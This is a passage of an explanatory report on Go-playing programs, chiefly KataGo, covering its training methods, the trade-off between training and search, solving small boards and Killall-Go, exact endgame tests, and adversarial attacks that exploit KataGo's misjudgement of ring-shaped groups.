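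To measure the effect of each improvement, Wu repeated the first two days of training without it. The table gives the factor by which training would have taken longer:

| Improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Predicting the score and the final owner of each point | 1.65 |
| Sharing information across the whole board | 1.60 |
| Giving the network some facts about Go, such as liberties and ladders | 1.55 |
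| Long searches on some moves and short ones on the rest | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Trying unlikely moves without teaching the network to prefer them | 1.25 |

The factors multiply to about 9. Wu suspects this is too low, because several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the two days ended.

The first improvement, training KataGo to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, helps because the winner alone is very little information to learn from. If Black loses after misjudging one corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was. When KataGo's ownership predictions are compared with the final board, the largest errors are in that corner.

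The second concerns distant parts of the board. Each layer of AlphaGo Zero's network combines information only from neighbouring points, so information from one corner must pass through many layers to reach another. But in a ko, the right move can depend on whether a player has a threat on the far side of the board. KataGo's network computes averages and maximum values over the entire board and provides them to every point.

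KataGo mixed long and short searches in training because its network's two outputs have conflicting needs. The policy learns best from long searches, which correct its mistakes, while the value learns best from many finished games. KataGo made a full search on only a quarter of its turns, with 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later. On the other turns it used 100 simulations at first and 200 later, and it did not train on those positions.

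The input to KataGo's network also includes some exact knowledge, such as which areas are safe by Benson's method, the test that MIGOS used to end its searches early. KataGo trained with several board sizes, komi values and ko rules, so a single network can play under all of them.

### How much of the strength comes from search

A good policy network plays well without search. AlphaGo's improved policy network chose each move directly from its probabilities and won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

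For AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues measured these Elo ratings, with five seconds per move for the programs that search:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

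Without any search, the network was almost as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui. Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program, although ratings so far apart are too uncertain to take this figure literally.

According to an estimate on KataGo's training site, doubling a program's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points when it searches several hundred simulations per move, enough to score 70% to 81% against the slower version. In 2014, people put the gain for chess programs at about 30 points, but chess games between strong programs often end in draws, which keeps rating differences small. KataGo's ratings come only from games between its own networks, so they may overstate the gain against other opponents.

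More hardware does not always help this much. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 22 times as many graphics processors as the single-machine version and won 77% of the games between them. That is a 210-point Elo advantage, or fewer than 50 points for each doubling of the processors. One likely reason is that simulations running at the same time can't use one another's results.

### Exchanging training for search

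A programmer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a better network or to search longer during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, compared the two in Hex. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He chose these sizes because the program MoHex can play perfectly on them, so he could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

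Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. Jones summarizes this roughly as a player with twice its opponent's computation winning about two thirds of the time. He points out that the same is true of a very simple game in which two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the other wins two thirds of the time. Jones doesn't know whether the similarity is more than a coincidence.

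On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. For example, a network that searches 512 positions per move should play about as well as one that has ten times the training and searches 34. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. He suggests that the two are close because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

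Whether to use more compute for training or for search depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes *T* units of compute and all the searches in the program's lifetime would take *S*. With ten times the training, the total changes from *T* + *S* to 10*T* + *S*/15, which is lower if *S* is more than about 9.6 times *T*. A program for a single match should therefore rely more on search, and one that thousands of people will use every day should get more training.

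The exchange has limits in both directions. Search can't shrink below a single position, which means playing directly from the network, and Jones found that each network's strength levels off as its search gets longer.

The results also show that playing well takes much less computation than solving a game. Jones's best 9×9 network needed less than three hours of training on one graphics processor to match MoHex in test games, whereas solving that board took up to 110 days per opening on 24 threads. The training required for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each increase in board size. If that trend continued for two more sizes, about six days of training would suffice for the 11×11 board. Nobody could confirm that the resulting network plays perfectly, because the 11×11 board is unsolved.

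It isn't clear how far Jones's exchange rate applies to other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar relations between training computation and strength in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board whose quarters rotate, but it did not establish a general rate for exchanging training against search.

More recent work on this question mostly concerns language models, which can spend extra computation on longer reasoning or on several attempts at an answer. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that results often improve roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. But it found no general law for computation at the time of use, partly because the methods differ and partly because the benefit depends on how hard the task is and how accurately the system can check its answers. *From Approximation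 to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats scaling laws as regularities within one controlled family of experiments. Jones's figure of fifteen to ten is similarly best read as a measurement for one method on one small Hex board.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's training has continued since November 2020 on volunteers' computers. By autumn 2026, 1,520 people had contributed more than 106 million games, compared with 4.2 million in Wu's original 19-day run. Volunteers were adding about 400,000 games a week. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), training the latest networks had taken more than 15,000 processor-days by 2022, about 29 times as many as the original run.

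Since March 2022, KataGo's search has stored positions in a graph instead of a tree, so different orders of moves can lead to the same entry. This gives it some of the benefit that exact solvers get from a transposition table.

In August 2026, the project began to use *transformers*, the type of neural network behind most language models. In a transformer, information can pass directly between any two points of the board. According to the developers, these networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, although problems in their training probably still limit them. KataGo's strength therefore hasn't reached a limit after seven years of work, so the earlier versions were some distance from perfect play.

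### Why the estimates are not proofs

When KataGo gives Black a 70% chance of winning, the figure is roughly a network's estimate of how often Black would win if KataGo played both sides. It is not the position's value under perfect play, which is either a win for Black or a win for White when the komi rules out ties.

The search improves the estimate but doesn't turn it into a proof, because it may never try the move that matters. In the version Wu described in 2019, an untried move starts with a handicap of up to 0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1, and its bonus must make up for this before the search will try it. If the best move found so far is worth about as much as the position as a whole, a move with a probability of 1% gets its first simulation after about 330 others, and a move with a probability of 0.01% gets its first after about 3.3 million.

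An exact solver can also skip moves, but only when it has shown that they can't change the result. KataGo skips moves that its network rates as unlikely to be good. If the network underrates a good move, KataGo will rarely play it in self-play games, so training may not correct the mistake. The noise added to searches during training reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. Opponents have found positions that KataGo misjudges badly enough to lose.

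Wu ran into the same limits when he used KataGo to build an opening book for the 9×9 board, after making a similar one for 7×7. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he recalls that the program kept changing its preferred moves as it found answers to its own play. For the book, he spent several months training a 9×9 network with many of the positions that KataGo had misjudged. Even then, it was easy to find side lines with a winning chance of about 70%, whereas in a solved game every line would have a definite result.

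*KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new version of the book, about 70% larger than the last. Most opening lines that the earlier book rated as draws kept that rating after the additional search, and the evaluations of most clearly bad moves moved closer to a certain loss. But the evaluations of some variations changed substantially, and it was impossible to know for certain from the earlier figures which evaluations would hold.

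## Go on the 7×7 board: a trusted answer without a proof

KataGo's evaluations are much more stable on 7×7 than on 9×9. With perfect play, Black seems to win by 9 points under area scoring and by 8 under Japanese rules. Nobody has proved either result, because the board has 49 points and the largest boards solved exactly have 30. Until 2020, the usual answer was a 9-point win for Black under both sets of rules.

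### How 9 became 8

Strong players, including some professionals, claimed to have solved 7×7 by 1989, and James Davies reported analysis by Japanese players in the 1990s. In 2015 the Chinese professional Li Zhe also arrived at 9. According to Huang's mailing-list summary, *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (2015), Li found only one best choice for each of the first three moves and five main lines that branched off within the first seven. Erik van der Werf, the developer of MIGOS, replied that human solutions like these had never been strict proofs, because as far as he knew nobody had turned them into a program. Another reader, using a machine translation of Li's article, understood it to say that the result could not be proved but was about 100% likely. According to a summary in iam3o5am's forum thread *Largest solved go board?*, the article called its result a "weak proof", though "study" was the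 better word.

In 2020, Go players working with KataGo found a move for White that these analyses had missed. White plays a stone inside Black's area, where Black can capture it, a kind of move Go players call a *probe*. The next diagram shows what White gains if Black simply surrounds this stone and the two that White adds to it. Black is X, White is O, and White is to move on both boards.

```
With the probe      Without it
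. . . . O . .       . . . . O . .
. . . O X b .       . . . O X b .
. . O O X a .       . . O O X a .
. O O X O X .       . O O X . . .
. X O X O O c       . X O X . . .
X . X X X X .       X . X X . . .
. X . . . . .       . X . . . . .
```

On the left, Black can capture White's three stones by playing at *c*, but until then those stones take liberties away from Black. When White cuts at *a*, the two black stones to its left have only one liberty, at *b*, and the black stone below it also has only one. Black can save them all only by capturing at *c*. White then plays *b* and breaks into the corner. On the right, Black can answer the cut by playing *b*, and White's stone is lost. Black ends up 4 points ahead in the line with the probe and 11 points ahead in the line without it.

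Black therefore has to fight back instead of surrounding the stones. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes the complicated fights that follow. Black seems to come out of them winning by 8 points under Japanese rules and 9 under area scoring. The probe also makes an early solid connection one of White's best moves, although most earlier analysts had rejected it.

The two scores differ because of who makes the last move. If Black moves last, Black has placed one more stone than White, and that stone is worth a point under area scoring but nothing under Japanese rules. In the older lines, Black wins by 9 under either method. In the new line, Black wins by only 8 under Japanese rules, but still by 9 under area scoring because Black moves last.

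Chou and colleagues had published the critical moves in 2011, after finding them with a program based on Monte Carlo tree search. They scored by area and did not report who would move last, so the new line looked no better for White than the old ones. Their program also misplayed some of the variations. Li may not have known of their paper. For nine years, anyone could have combined the published moves with Japanese counting and suspected that the answer was 8.

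### How KataGo's book grows

KataGo's developers published two opening books for 7×7 in 2021, one for each way of scoring. They set the komi to 9 in one and 8 in the other, so that perfect play should end in a tie. Once the program evaluates a position correctly, its estimated winning chance should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%.

A book begins with the empty board and grows over many thousands of rounds. KataGo's introduction to the books gives these steps for each round:

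1. The program chooses 64 positions in the book to extend.
2. In each one, it bans the moves that the book already contains and searches the rest with about 15,000 simulations. It adds the move that comes out best.
3. It then bans that move too, and runs a search half as long to update its estimates of the moves that are left.

Banning moves is useful because an ordinary search runs most of its simulations on the moves it rates highest. If the book already contains moves A and B, banning them makes the next search run all of its simulations on other moves, so a strong but unlikely-looking reply may get thousands of simulations instead of a handful.

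To choose which positions to extend, the program gives every move a penalty based on the network's rating of the move, the move's results so far and rough measures of uncertainty, among other things. A position's total is the smallest sum of penalties along any path to it, plus an amount for the position itself. The program extends the positions with the lowest totals. The developers also adjusted penalties by hand to force deeper analysis of lines that people had claimed were best. On 7×7, none of this extra analysis showed that a move the program had rejected was better than its first choice.

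The book did correct mistakes deeper in the tree. In one variation, KataGo's ordinary search misjudges a move that lets White turn the left side of the board into a seki. Under area scoring, the seki limits Black's lead to 7 points before komi, so White wins after komi. Japanese rules do not count White's eyes in the seki, so Black still leads by 8 before komi and the move is as good as any other.

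As the 7×7 books grew to 50 times their earlier size, KataGo's evaluations of the main lines hardly ever changed in the first five to seven moves. On 8×8, its evaluations of important openings changed several times. It sometimes rated a line as a draw after millions of simulations and later found that it was a loss.

The developers suspect that most of the preferred 7×7 lines are perfect, and that a program that follows the book and then uses a strong search may be close to unbeatable. They still don't call the game solved. The books cover a tiny share of possible games and almost certainly contain some wrong evaluations, and many positions have winning chances far from 0%, 50% or 100%. The books' stability is good evidence, but the searches behind them relied on similar neural networks and could share the same errors. The human answer of 9 had also been stable for about 30 years.

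### Why absurd moves matter in a proof

A proof that Black wins by exactly 9 would need a strategy for each player, as in checkers. Each strategy would have to answer every legal move by the opponent, even one that sacrifices a group without gaining anything.

Neural networks are less reliable in positions that follow absurd moves. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* that a network like AlphaZero's learns from games in which both sides play well, while most positions in a proof come after bad moves by the losing side. As with Othello, wrong estimates can waste hours of searching without invalidating the proof.

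Wu and colleagues work on a related game, 7×7 Killall-Go. Black places two stones on the first turn, and then the players alternate. Black wins by capturing every white stone, and White wins if any survive. Experts believe that White can always win. The University of Alberta (2024) describes the game as starting with a pass by White. If White can live even after passing, Black can't win all 49 points in ordinary 7×7 Go, but this would not show whether Black's margin is 9.

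### A network that predicts the cost of a proof

A value network estimates the chance of winning, regardless of how hard the win is to prove. Suppose White has two winning moves, and a solver would need 1,000 positions to prove that the first wins and a million to prove that the second does. A value network may rate both at nearly 100%. A *proof-cost network* instead predicts the logarithm of the number of positions needed, which in base 10 is 3 for the first move and 6 for the second. The search therefore starts with the move that is easier to prove.

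The network learns from games against itself, as AlphaZero does, but White aims for positions that take little computation to solve and Black for positions that take a lot. During a proof, a central program keeps the top of the search tree, as in the checkers project. It hands a position to another program when the network predicts that solving it will take little enough computation.

### Relevance zones

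A *relevance zone* is the part of the board that a proof depends on. Here is part of the bottom edge of a 7×7 board, with Black to move:

```
O O O O O O
O a b c d O
```

White can always make two eyes. If Black plays *a* or *b*, White can play *c*, and if Black plays anywhere else, White can play *b*. The zone consists of the eight white stones and the four empty points. The other 37 points do not matter, so the solver can treat all of Black's moves there as a single case.

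The solver can also reuse the proof in any position where these 12 points are the same. The other 37 points can be empty, black or white in up to 3^37 (about 4.5×10^17) combinations. An ordinary transposition table would need a separate entry for each.

When Black is to move, a position's zone has to include the zones for all of Black's relevant replies, so its size depends on which winning moves White chooses. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the solver's answers to four black moves had zones in different parts of the board, which together covered all of it. Other winning moves kept every zone in the lower left corner.

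To find such moves, Lin and colleagues solve a position again and again. Each time, they forbid the solver to use any point outside the last zone and one point inside it. In their best version, the point inside is the one that the fewest zones in the proof depend on. If the solver fails, they try a different point, and they stop after five failures in a row. Across 10,000 Killall-Go positions, the average zone shrank from 26.5 points to 22.8, or 85.95% of its original size. They did not measure how much time the smaller zones would save in solving the whole game.

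### Retraining during the search

A network trained before the search begins may be wrong about the positions the proof needs. Wu and colleagues therefore kept training theirs while the solver was running. The trainer collected positions the search had recently reached, played games from them and produced an updated network about every two minutes. It did not matter if the network forgot what it had learned about earlier positions, because their proofs were already stored.

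They tested this on 16 openings, each made up of Black's first two stones, White's reply and one more black stone. Experts, including a top-ranked professional, helped choose them. Both versions of the solver used nine graphics processors and proved that White wins all 16. The table shows the totals and two individual openings.

| Opening | Positions, fixed network | Positions, retrained network | Time, fixed network | Time, retrained network |
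|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 62.1 billion | 13.5 billion | 284 hours | 67 hours |
| JA | 8.96 billion | 1.29 billion | 39.5 hours | 6.2 hours |
| SA | 51 million | 42 million | 15.6 minutes | 16.5 minutes |

With retraining, the solver needed 21.69% as many positions and 23.54% as much time as it did without. The gain was largest on hard openings. On an easy one like SA, the search ended before the retraining could make up for the processor it used.

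In opening JA, much of the difference came from a single position where White had two promising moves. The original network gave one a probability of 42% and the other 13%. With this network fixed, the solver searched 1.63 billion positions there, 1.48 billion of them after the 42% move. The retrained network soon indicated that the other move was easier to prove, and the solver needed only 136 million positions in all.

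### A database of seki

White also wins Killall-Go by reaching a seki, because the white stones stay on the board. A solver that doesn't recognize seki has to keep searching until Black makes a losing move inside it, which may happen only much later in the game.

In *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database*, Tsai, Wei and colleagues (2024) prepared a list of such positions in advance. Their program generated every area of five to eight points surrounded by white stones, with black stones inside and two or three points left empty. It then searched each pattern twice, once where Black had to move first inside the area and once where White did. A pattern is a seki if the player who moves first loses both times. Of about 3.06 million patterns, 254,342 were sekis. The computation took less than eight hours.

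The database helped most where seki was likely. With it, the solver took 482 seconds to finish one such opening that it had previously failed to finish in a day. On two typical openings, the database cut the solving time by 10% and 18%. It covers only enclosed areas, so it does not recognize a seki whose shared liberties are open to the rest of the board.

### What remains of Killall-Go

As of December 2026, nobody has published a proof for the whole game. Lin and colleagues left this for future work in 2025, and in October 2026 Kharma and Schintke described the work so far as solving openings. The *Research Publications* list of the Reinforcement Learning and Games Lab, one of the Taiwanese groups behind the project, includes papers from 2026 but no complete solution.

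The 16 openings are a small part of what a proof must cover. Black can place the first two stones in 1,176 ways, or 171 after merging rotations and reflections, and White needs an answer to each. Wu and colleagues solved openings from only four of these starts. They chose Black's most difficult replies, so many of the others should be easier. But some other replies that the network suggested remained unsolved after a day. The researchers expected to finish two of the four starts with more computing power, but thought the other two would need new methods.

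### Seven problems from Cho Chikun's dictionary

With relevance zones, programs can also solve some local problems on the full 19×19 board. In a *life-and-death problem*, one player tries to save a group and the other tries to kill it. Shih and colleagues tested their first such solver on 106 of these problems from a dictionary by Cho Chikun, a leading professional. It solved 68, while an earlier program solved 11. Storing the zones as reusable patterns later raised the total to 83 within the same limit of five minutes per problem.

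*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) examined seven of these solutions. In one problem, the solver spent most of its time on a move that was not the quickest way to live. It needed 373,086 positions when it stored whole boards but only 12,566 when it stored patterns, because the patterns it learned from that move also applied after the better one.

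The solver's answers differed from the book's in two problems. In one, the book rejects a move that keeps the group alive but gives up two stones and leaves less territory. The solver accepted this move because it tested only whether the group lives. In the other, the book gives a single correct first move, but the solver proved that a second one also works. With this second move, White adds liberties to two stones on the left before attacking from the inside.

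The network misjudged some rare patterns, especially *ishi-no-shita* ("under the stones"), in which a player lets some stones be captured and then plays on the points where they stood. In one problem that Black can win, the network gave White 0.99 after one of the moves, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In another, White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner. After the correct first move, the network gave Black 0.99, but the search eventually lowered this to −0.95.

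Shih and colleagues suspect that these patterns were too rare in the training data. The mistakes slowed the solver but did not affect its answers, because it accepts a group as alive only after finding a reply to every attack. KataGo's book has no such check, so a similar mistake at the end of an important line could change its result for the whole 7×7 board.

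## How far KataGo is from perfect play

Nobody can check most of KataGo's moves on the standard board, because that would require a solution to Go. But some late endgames can be solved exactly, so researchers can identify KataGo's mistakes in them. Other researchers have trained programs solely to beat KataGo, to find out how badly it can play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, also beat it in a match in which he started with two handicap stones.

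### Endgames that split into separate fights

Late in a game, safe stones, which can't be captured, often divide the board into small undecided areas. A move in one area then doesn't affect the score in the others. Müller and Gasser (1996) used this fact in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* to write a program that plays some endgames perfectly. It finds the safe stones with an extension of Benson's method, searches each area separately and then combines the results.

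Searching areas separately takes far less work than searching them together. Within one area, the same player may move several times in a row, because the opponent may be playing elsewhere. Ignoring captures, an area with *n* empty points therefore has roughly 2^*n* × *n*! sequences of moves. For six points this is 46,080, so five such areas have about 230,000. Searching the same 30 points as a single board would involve 30! sequences, or about 3×10^32.

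The results are harder to combine than they might seem, because a player can move in only one area at a time. Suppose that three areas are left, and that the numbers are the points Black gets in each:

| Area | If White moves first | If Black moves first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 if White answers, 9 if Black gets a second move |

Black is to move and needs 6 points to win. If Black takes the 4 points in A, White plays in C, and Black gets only 1 more point in B, for a total of 5. Black should start in C. White has to answer there, since Black would otherwise get 9 points, and Black then takes A for a total of 6.

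The mathematics of such sums is called *combinatorial game theory*. It gives each area a value that accounts for every order of moves, including several in a row by one player. A solver can then compare moves in different areas by their *incentive*, which measures how much a move improves the position for the player who makes it. A move whose incentive is at least as good as all the others is a best move, and the solver can play it without further search. Sometimes two incentives can't be ranked, because which is better depends on the rest of the board. The solver then runs a minimax search on only the moves that might be best.

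### KataGo against an exact solver

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used a solver of this kind to check KataGo's moves. Its hardest test was 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White is to move and can win by half a point, but usually only one or two moves are correct.

They added three other sets. The first contains the same problems with the areas separated more clearly. The second contains every position that arose as the solver played nine of these modified problems to the end. The third contains simplified versions of one problem. The table shows how often KataGo found a correct move with a weak and a strong network, averaged over five runs. "With search" means 100 simulations.

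| Test set | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak with search | Strong network alone | Strong with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of simulations ten times, to 102,400. The results on the hard problems improved steadily to about 60% with the weak network, but with the strong network they improved at first and then got worse.

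In one problem, White's only winning move is on the bottom edge, but KataGo chose three different losing moves in different searches. It initially gave one of these moves a low probability, but after about 25,600 simulations nearly all of its search went to that move. It estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% for every move, including the winning one.

The second problem has four winning moves. KataGo switched to one of them after about 1,600 simulations, but with more search it changed to a losing move. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were about equally high, so the search had little basis for choosing between them.

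KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors, narrow passages that one player enters point by point while the other tries to block. Moves in two such corridors can differ in value by a small fraction of a point. According to Husna and Müller, the network has not learned these differences and often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less. This may be because such a small difference seldom decides an ordinary game, so the network rarely loses in self-play by making this mistake.

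KataGo also played complete endgames against the solver, with 500 simulations per move. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-game positions and in all of those that started from the simplified versions. Even a low error rate adds up when a single mistake loses the game. If a program has a 98.3% chance of playing each move correctly, it has about a 92% chance of playing five in a row correctly.

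KataGo was better at finding a winning move than at finding the one with the best incentive. In the perfect-game positions where one incentive was clearly best, it chose a winning move 97.6% of the time with 100 simulations, but the move with the best incentive only 85.0% of the time. In the simplified problems, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. Choosing a different winning move is not a mistake, but these choices suggest that KataGo often succeeds because the position leaves some room for error.

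### Constructed problems and real games

KataGo probably plays ordinary endgames better than its score of 58.2% suggests. The hard problems contain many small areas of similar value, and White wins by only half a point if every choice is right. Most of the easier positions had between four and ten winning moves, and the strong network rarely failed in those positions.

The problems also leave out much of what makes real endgames difficult. An exact solver needs clearly separated areas and has trouble when the result depends on a ko. Müller and Gasser show that removing a single stone from a problem can leave three areas no longer fully separate. Some of the stones between them are then not completely safe, because they would die if Black got every move in all three areas. The areas therefore affect one another slightly, and treating them as independent is only an approximation. In many other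 real endgames, the areas are too large for an exhaustive search.

The tests prove that KataGo can lose a won game even when the game is nearly over. They don't measure how many points it loses over a whole game, because there are no exact answers for the opening and the middle game. They also predate KataGo's transformer networks.

### Awari and chess programs checked against exact answers

Programs for other games have turned out to be less accurate than people thought. People had assumed that Marvin and Softwari, the two best programs for the traditional African board game Awari, were almost perfect. In 2002, John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game and compared the programs' moves with their database of perfect play. Marvin had chosen a correct move only 82% of the time and Softwari only 87%, according to Husna and Müller.

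The positions were not equally hard, so these percentages can't be compared directly with KataGo's. But they show that the strongest players of a game can make many mistakes without anyone noticing, because a mistake doesn't affect the results if no opponent is good enough to exploit it.

In chess, researchers can use endgame tablebases to check a program's moves. A group that included Müller did this for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. With more training or deeper search, it found correct moves much more often. In some positions, however, the network's first choice was right and a small search replaced it with a wrong move. Some endgames with only five pieces were still far too hard for the strongest network, even with a deep search.

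### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Besides waiting for mistakes, an opponent can steer the game toward positions that KataGo misjudges. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to do this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

The researchers trained the attacker with a variation of AlphaZero's method. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it could plan for KataGo's likely mistakes. The researchers needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice but did not use its weights. The attacker started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its own play improved.

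The first successful attack exploited the rules for ending the game. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules KataGo was using have no such step, so a player must capture dead stones before the game ends. The attacker secured a small corner and left some hopeless stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

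One could fairly object that this is weak evidence about KataGo's skill at Go, since people would have scored the same position as a win for KataGo. The early attacks also worked mainly against KataGo with little or no search. *Champion Model Is No Go*, an article about an early version of the research, reports that the attacker's success rate fell to 54% when KataGo used 64 simulations per move.

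To answer the first objection, the researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented it from passing while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The passing attack then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against this patched version, and this attacker learned to win by capturing stones instead.

### The cyclic attack

The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. This simplified position shows the last stage, with KataGo as Black (X) and the outer white stones safe:

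```
O O O O O O O
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X .
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

The ring has one liberty left, the open point on the right. White can capture all 16 black stones by playing there. If it is Black's turn, Black can save the ring by playing in the centre, which captures the eight white stones inside and makes plenty of room for two eyes.

An amateur who counts liberties can see the danger well in advance. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

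The second objection, that KataGo was searching too little, does not explain these results:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Version | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that with 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. The attacker used only 600 simulations per move in these games.

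More search helps KataGo, but slowly. Raising the search from 4,096 to 10 million simulations, about 11 doublings, cut the attacker's success rate from 97.3% to 72%. In Elo terms, KataGo gained roughly 460 points, or about 40 per doubling. This figure is rough because the last match had just 50 games, but it is far below the 150 to 250 points per doubling estimated from games between KataGo's own networks, which used much less search. Tests in which a program plays only against itself can therefore greatly overstate how much search protects it from other opponents.

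The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, and no single set of Elo ratings can express this cycle. KataGo can be stronger than any person by the usual measures and still perform very poorly in the worst case.

### People learn the method

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the program's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat any opponent almost every time. KataGo still lost to Pelrine with 100,000 simulations per move, and so did Leela Zero, another open-source program.

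Other programs have the same weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among those that lose to cyclic attacks. The attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People adapted the method to other programs much better because they understood the idea behind it and could adjust when a program replied unexpectedly.

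People had used KataGo as a training partner for years, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the problem before. Checking whether strong programs agreed would not have revealed it either, since many of them had the same problem.

### Defences that stop only the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker, which by May 2023 lost all 50 test games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang's team then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. The retrained attacker used a slightly different cyclic attack and won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

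Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was a repeated contest, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. During KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were against itself. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won:

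| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 network | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
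| After nine rounds | cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The May 2024 network did worse than the older one at the same amount of search, although its training included positions from the two attacks on its predecessor. But it faced a different attacker, which had learned to build larger and longer rings.

In the *gift attack*, KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one stone back. Superko forbids this capture, so a group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with superko and its network's input marks the moves that superko forbids.

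The nine-round defence was at least partly successful. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it met in training, and the separately trained attacker almost never won once KataGo used 4,096 simulations. But the attacker from the last round, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the defended network, still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536. The shapes inside the rings varied from one attack to the next, which makes little difference to a person but was enough to mislead KataGo again.

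Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. All the vulnerable programs had used convolutional networks, whose layers mainly combine information from neighbouring points, whereas a ring extends across a large part of the board. They therefore trained a Go program of professional strength with a transformer, which does not have this limit, but it also lost to cyclic attacks. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgements.

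### The cyclic weakness in 2026

In August 2026, Nate Morse, an American Go teacher who follows KataGo's development, told Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that the best-known cyclic attacks no longer work because KataGo has trained on the positions it used to misjudge. He expects KataGo to have many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand than a ring of stones. Shin Jin-seo sometimes points out KataGo recommendations that he believes are wrong.

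This fits the earlier experiments, in which training also stopped the known attacks. A harder test is an attacker trained from scratch or retrained against the new version, and earlier versions of KataGo failed that test each time. Morse's account doesn't establish whether the 2026 networks would pass it. Their switch to transformers isn't enough reason to expect that they would, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness.

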